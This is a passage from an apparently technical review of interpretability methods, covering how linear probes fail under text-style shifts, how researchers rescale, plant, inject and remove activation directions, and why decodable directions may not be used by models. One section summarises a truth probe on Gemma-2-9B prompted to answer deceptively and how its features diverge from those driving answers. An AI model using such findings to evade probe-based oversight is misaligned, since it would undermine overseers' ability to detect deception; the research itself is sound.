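A frozen probe can also fail on an unchanged network when it is applied to a different kind of text. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They used 500 exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model rewrote every question and answer in four styles.

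The table compares a probe trained on the textbook style with probes trained on the style in which they were tested. All values are AUROCs on the same 100 held-out questions, averaged over the four models:

| Style of the test questions | Probe trained on textbook style | Probe trained on the test style |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient's question | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Informal internet post | 0.696 | 0.730 |
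| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.684 |

For patients' questions, refitting the probe recovers the whole loss, so correctness can be decoded as well as in the textbook style. For clinical notes, refitting recovers only about a third. The remaining loss may mean that the models separate correct from incorrect answers less well when the text consists of abbreviations and fragments. Nonlinear storage is probably not the main reason, because a nonlinear probe trained on the textbook style improved the AUROC by only 0.037 on average.

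These results use whichever layer worked best for each style, but a frozen probe in actual use could not switch layers this way. When Mishra and colleagues fixed the layer that worked best on textbook questions, the average drop on the other styles grew from 0.095 to 0.160. The best threshold on the probe's estimated probability was even less stable, ranging from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles for one of the models.

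A new medical specialty lowered the AUROC by only 0.03 on average. A new source of questions had a larger effect. The frozen probe's AUROC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and by 0.21, to 0.561, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exams.

Mishra and colleagues trained and tested a new probe on MedMCQA questions and answers that a language model had rewritten in textbook style. The new probe reached 0.766, but the frozen probe already reached 0.727 on the same text. Rewriting the text therefore produced most of the apparent near-full recovery, and refitting the probe added only about 0.04.

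## Changing the signal on purpose

Accuracy and signal amplitude often change together. In Smith and colleagues' brain scans, both grew with the contrast of the gratings, and in the transformer that Fu and colleagues studied, both grew during training. Neither result proves that amplitude raised accuracy, because a new contrast, layer or checkpoint can also alter the background variation and the feature direction. A better test is to change only the signal in the activations, keep the rest as the network computed it, and see whether accuracy changes.

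### Rescaling one component

Suppose a feature has an amplitude of 4 at one layer and 2 at a later one, where probe accuracy is also lower. A researcher can restore the lost amplitude as follows:

1. Estimate the common mean m and the feature direction u at the later layer from training examples.
2. Multiply each activation's component along u by a factor s (here 2) and leave the rest alone: x′ = x + (s − 1)(u · (x − m)) u.
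3. Train a new probe on x′ and measure its held-out accuracy.
4. Run the network again with x′ in place of x and record how its output changes.

A well-fitted probe will not improve in step 3, because the multiplication enlarges the background variation along u as much as it enlarges the signal. If accuracy does rise, the original probe was poorly fitted, for instance because the penalty was too strong for such a small component.

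A researcher can raise the amplitude without raising the background only by moving the class means apart, using x′ = x + y · (g/2) · u. This adds g to Δ and leaves σ unchanged, but it requires the label y of every example, including the test examples, and encodes that label in the activations. A refitted probe would also improve if the shift ran along a random direction, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

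The table compares the two methods for three causes of a drop in probe accuracy from 98 per cent. The second row uses the earlier example of a quiet and a loud coordinate, with λ = 0.001, and shrinks only the quiet coordinate.

| Cause of the drop | Accuracy after the drop | Component multiplied back | Class means moved back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal halved, background unchanged | 84% | 84% | 98% |
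| Quiet coordinate shrunk tenfold, penalty unchanged | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| Background doubled, signal unchanged | 84% | No lost amplitude | No lost amplitude |

The network's output in step 4 shows whether later layers depend on the amplitude. If they use the feature and responded less because its amplitude fell, raising the amplitude again should restore the response. If the output stays the same, they probably don't use this direction. A change in the output is harder to interpret, because the multiplication also enlarges any other feature that overlaps with u. Rescaling an unrelated direction with the same variance shows how much of the change would come from any similar disturbance to the activation.

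Tests of the model's output also need a control question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A strong injection at the earliest layer raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19. But the same injection raised it by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so it had made "yes" more likely whatever the question.

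### Planting a signal of known size

When a probe fails at a late layer, the feature may be absent, or its signal may be too weak for the probe to detect with the available data. Planting an artificial signal shows how weak a signal the probe can detect.

The researcher takes stored activations from a single class, so that the real feature does not interfere, and splits them at random into two labelled groups. The researcher then shifts the groups apart by a distance g along a chosen direction, trains a probe in the usual way and tests it on held-out examples. The probe's detection floor is the smallest g that it detects reliably over several random labellings.

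The floor depends heavily on the amount of training data. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates and an uncorrelated background with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Under the earlier approximation for limited data, a probe that points along the estimated difference between class means needs a g of 1.48 to reach 60 per cent accuracy with 1,000 training examples, 0.89 with 10,000, and 0.51 with unlimited data. Doubling the background's standard deviation doubles all three values.

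Planting the same g at two layers helps to explain a drop in accuracy between them. Because the planted amplitude is equal at both layers, lower accuracy on the planted signal at the later layer must come from the background or the fitting. If accuracy on the planted signal is the same at both layers but accuracy on the real feature is lower at the later one, the real feature has probably lost amplitude or moved into noisier directions.

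*How large an effect would we have seen?* (Adeika and Osuagwu, 2026) uses brain recordings to show how much detection floors can differ. The recordings were scalp EEG, which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the head, from ten volunteers who had silently imagined saying one of four Spanish words for directions. The researchers planted a signal in the recordings by weakening each person's rhythms between 8 and 30 hertz, in a spatial pattern that depended on the word. They counted the signal as detected if a decoder's average accuracy reached 30.3 per cent (chance was 25), at least eight of the ten people individually exceeded that level, and the group result was statistically significant.

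One decoder applied logistic regression to the strength of the rhythms at each electrode. Another was EEGNet, a small neural network that learns from the raw signal. In the table, "same person" means the decoder was trained and tested on one person's data, and "new person" means it was tested on someone who was not in the training data.

| Planted reduction (microvolts) | Logistic regression, same person | EEGNet, same person | EEGNet, new person |
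|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| 0.54 | 57.8% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| 1.08 | 81.7% | 25.7% | 30.4% |
| 2.16 | 93.0% | 25.8% | 66.2% |
| 4.31 | 98.1% | 28.8% | 77.2% |

Logistic regression detected a reduction of 0.54 microvolts, which is 10 per cent of the ongoing rhythm. Within one person, EEGNet missed a reduction eight times as large. Adeika and Osuagwu attribute this partly to EEGNet averaging its filtered signals over time, because the average of an oscillation is close to zero however strong the oscillation is. A network that squares the signals before averaging them reached 45.9 per cent at 2.16 microvolts.

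EEGNet's design cannot be the whole explanation, because the network detected the stronger signals when it trained on the other nine people, with about 2,012 trials instead of 179. A null result from one decoder and one amount of data therefore cannot establish that a signal is absent.

A detection floor also applies only to the kind of signal planted. Logistic regression on rhythm strength did not detect words that differed only in the timing of the rhythm, at any signal strength the researchers tried. Similarly, a floor measured by shifting class means in a neural network would not apply to a feature that a linear probe could not read at all, like "country" in the small text classifier.

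A strong natural signal is a less reliable test than a planted one, because its source may not be what the researcher assumes. EEG researchers often check their decoders on words spoken aloud. In this dataset, 128 scalp electrodes gave 42.3 per cent accuracy on spoken words, but two electrodes at the lips gave 74.3 per cent, so the check was probably measuring muscle activity.

### Following an injected vector through later layers

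A researcher can also plant a signal inside a running network and follow it from layer to layer. Hahami and colleagues did this with their concept vectors. At every later layer, they subtracted the ordinary activation from the altered one and measured how much of the difference still pointed along the injected vector v:

projection = (x_injected − x_ordinary) · v / ‖v‖

This projection, the amplitude of the injected signal along its original direction, decayed roughly exponentially with depth. The decay is more informative than a similar decline in a natural feature would be, because the researchers knew exactly what they had added and where.

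An added vector stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, so a falling projection means that later layers responded to the injection by writing in the opposite direction. The same paper also found that the cosine similarity between the altered and ordinary activations rose, but this is weaker evidence of cancellation because the cosine can rise just because the stream grows. For example, if a perturbation of length 6 is perpendicular to a stream of length 10, the cosine is 0.86. If the stream grows to length 60 and the perturbation stays the same, the cosine rises to 0.995.

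The projection can also shrink because the perturbation turns. Turning the perturbation by 60 degrees halves the projection without changing the perturbation's length. *Steering Awareness* (2025) found that the perturbations from 18 different injected concepts turned increasingly towards one shared direction between layers 28 and 41. This direction was associated with detecting the injection. Comparing the projection with the perturbation's full length would distinguish turning from cancellation.

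Hahami and colleagues also found that usable information can remain as a signal fades. They injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. They then read an answer at each depth by applying the model's output layer to the activation at the prompt's last token. This answer was right 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and 72 per cent at layer 20. Attention had evidently carried information about the injection to another token while the injected vector was fading. A probe for only the original vector at the original tokens could have missed this information.

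### Removing a direction and refitting

Setting s to zero removes the component along a direction altogether. Researchers often do this with the direction of a probe's weights. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

x′ = x − (ŵ · x) ŵ

After trying to remove a feature from the representation, researchers run the network and treat the loss of task accuracy as a measure of how much the network needed that feature. This makes sense only if the removal worked, which they can check by refitting the probe.

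*Refit the Probe* ran this check on small networks with four layers of 128 coordinates. The networks included transformers, two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU) and two versions of Mamba, a newer recurrent design. They learned three tasks:

- Parity: whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far.
- Permutations: how a sequence of swaps has rearranged three objects.
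- Brackets: how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested at each point.

Removing the probe's direction barely changed the accuracy that a new probe could reach. Probe accuracy for brackets in the transformer's first layer was 1.000 before and after the removal. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 trained networks, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

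The effect on the networks varied much more. The transformer lost almost a third of its accuracy on brackets, although a probe could still read the depth perfectly. On parity and permutations, networks lost between 0 and 4.9 per cent. The size of the loss can't show whether a network needs the feature, because the feature was still there.

The paper explains this with an example in which the network stores a label y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads only the first coordinate, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. The network fails after the removal if it relies on the first coordinate, but is unaffected if it relies on the second.

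A probe can also still detect a feature after one direction is removed when the two coordinates are not copies. In the example of the quiet and loud coordinates, the best probe points almost entirely along the quiet one. Removing the probe's direction lowers the accuracy of the best refitted probe from 98 to 69 per cent, because the loud coordinate still carries some signal. Removing the direction between the class means instead makes the means equal, and the refitted probe's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. With two classes, this second method always reduces well-trained logistic regression to chance. However, the difference between the means also includes any other average difference between the two sets of examples, such as sentence length, so removing it may delete more than the intended feature.

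*Refit the Probe* used a more thorough method called iterative nullspace projection. It removes a probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, removes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or 100 directions have gone. As a control, the paper removed the same number of random directions. The losses in the table are shares of the network's accuracy above chance, averaged over four training runs:

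| Task and network | Directions removed | Refitted probe | Network's loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46% | 0% |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31.4% | 93% | 59% |

Chance accuracy is 50 per cent for parity, 16.7 for permutations and 9.1 for brackets. Most networks that had seemed unaffected by losing one direction failed almost completely once linear probes could hardly read the feature. For brackets, removing any 100 of the 128 directions does great damage, so removing only 32 gives a fairer comparison. The loss is then 83 per cent for the probes' directions and 4 per cent for random ones.

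One Mamba network trained on parity lost no accuracy, even though a new probe on its last layer scored only 51.4 per cent. Everything the output used had to pass through that layer, so the parity must have survived there in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

In larger pretrained models, the removal was less complete. Removing 256 of 768 directions brought probes down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. Pythia-160M still lost 71 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on parity, compared with 2 per cent when random directions were removed, but results differed widely between training runs.

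A probe can read a feature accurately at a layer where removing the probe's direction barely affects the model. *Refit the Probe* fine-tuned a Mamba model with 130 million parameters on brackets and found that probe accuracy peaked at 99.0 per cent in layer 23. Removing the probe's direction at that layer lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 46.3 points at layer 19. These drops measure the network's sensitivity to losing one direction, not its reliance on the feature, but they are a good reason not to assume that the layer with the highest probe accuracy matters most.

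### Readable directions and used directions

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weakly decodable features from steerable ones. A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe can predict it on data like the training data. It is steerable if the model's actions change accordingly when a researcher moves the activation along the probe's weights until the probe outputs a different value.

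*Pretty Linear Liars* shows that an accurate probe can point in a direction that the network does not use. One experiment used probes for people's birth years at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. The researchers took the component along the probe's direction from one person's activation and put it into another's. If the model used this direction, its prediction should move towards the first person's birth decade.

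Without any swap, predictions missed that decade by 3.7 decades (the root mean square error). Swapping along the direction of an unpenalised probe left the error at 3.7. Swapping along the best ridge probe's direction reduced it to 2.7, and a direction found by optimising the swaps themselves reduced it to 2.5. The ridge direction therefore had a partial effect. The researchers chose the ridge probe's penalty using the swap results, so an ordinary ridge probe might do worse.

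Held-out data showed that the unpenalised probe had overfitted. Its squared error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. But high held-out accuracy does not guarantee that changing the activations along a probe's direction will change the output. In a small transformer that tracked a hidden state, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out data, yet changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect on the output.

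This is probably because unpenalised probes give large weights to directions in which activations hardly vary. In Llama-2-7B, the variance along the unpenalised probe's direction was 0.021, compared with 3.83 along the ridge probe's. But large variance along a direction is not enough for it to influence a particular feature. The ridge probe gave little weight to the direction with the most variance (25,570).

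*Decodability is Not Causality* makes the same comparison for a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was prompted to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". A sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper ranks these features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the answer is to them. Only 12 features are in the top 100 of both rankings.

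Removing features on both lists reversed 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that only the probe used reversed 6 per cent, and removing random features reversed 1 per cent. Yet the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones. The features that most affect a probe's score may therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

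### Equal changes in direction and norm

Comparing the importance of an activation's direction and norm requires changes of equal size. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved each activation a fixed distance d, either by changing its norm or by rotating it in a random direction. For an activation of norm r, this means multiplying the norm by 1 ± d/r or rotating the activation by arccos(1 − d²/(2r²)). When r is 20 and d is 5, the norm changes by 25 per cent or the activation rotates by 14.4 degrees.

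They applied these changes to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where activations typically had norms of 15 to 25. They measured the increase in language-modelling loss and how often the model preferred sentences like "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs". Without the changes, it did so 89.5 per cent of the time.

| Distance moved | Measure | Norm changed | Direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
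| 1 | Increase in loss | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | Increase in loss | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 5 | Fall in agreement accuracy | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |

At a distance of 1, changing the direction did 42.9 times as much damage to language modelling as changing the norm. But changing the norm damaged subject-verb agreement far more than changing the direction did.

Changing the norm has little effect on language modelling, as one would expect, since each layer receives a normalised copy of the stream. The effect on agreement is more surprising. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm helps encode a word's position in the sentence's grammatical structure, but the correlation they report is weak (0.14). The agreement test compares two nearly identical sentences, so damage that affects both equally cancels out. This may explain why the model still chose correctly 87.9 per cent of the time after its loss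 had risen by 3.757.

Probe accuracy would not have predicted these results. A part-of-speech probe scored 81.6 per cent using only the direction of the activations and 29.7 per cent using only their norm (chance was 16.7 per cent). The rotations that badly damaged language modelling lowered the direction probe's accuracy by only 1.7 points. A random step of length 5 in 1,024 dimensions moves an activation by about 0.16 along any one feature direction, so it may barely affect a probe.

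The pattern also depends on the model. Direction mattered more for loss in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, but in TinyLlama-1.1B, changing the norm did about five times as much damage as changing the direction at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect this is because TinyLlama uses a different normalisation method, RMSNorm. But RMSNorm also removes differences in norm before each layer, so it is not clear why it would make the norm more important.

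### Activations the network would never produce

An intervention may change the output only because it creates an activation that never occurs naturally. Random rotations are especially likely to do this. If Pythia's activations vary in as few dimensions as those Ying and colleagues studied, most random rotations would push them in directions where they normally hardly vary, which would cause some of the damage. Changes in norm can also be unnatural. In six of the seven models Aparin and Gaintseva measured, the norm at the last token varied by only 6 to 9 per cent, well below the 25 per cent in the example.

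Unnatural activations can also make an intervention seem to work. *Pretty Linear Liars* notes that they may trigger pathways the network never normally uses, so the output changes as expected but for the wrong reason. The researchers therefore swapped components between real people instead of choosing values themselves. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the shared features took away only 5.7 per cent of the activation's norm on average, and the model still always answered "True" or "False". General damage therefore probably doesn't explain the reversed answers, but an unusual pathway still might.

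A value that is natural on its own can be unnatural in combination with the rest of the activation. Suppose two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Values of 2 and −2 are common enough in either coordinate, but an activation with 2 in one and −2 in the other lies 8.9 standard deviations from the mean along the direction in which the coordinates differ. Checking one coordinate at a time would miss this. A researcher can instead measure the distance using the full covariance matrix and compare it with the distances for real activations. Replacing the whole activation with one from another input avoids the problem at that token and layer, but it changes every other feature along with the one under test.
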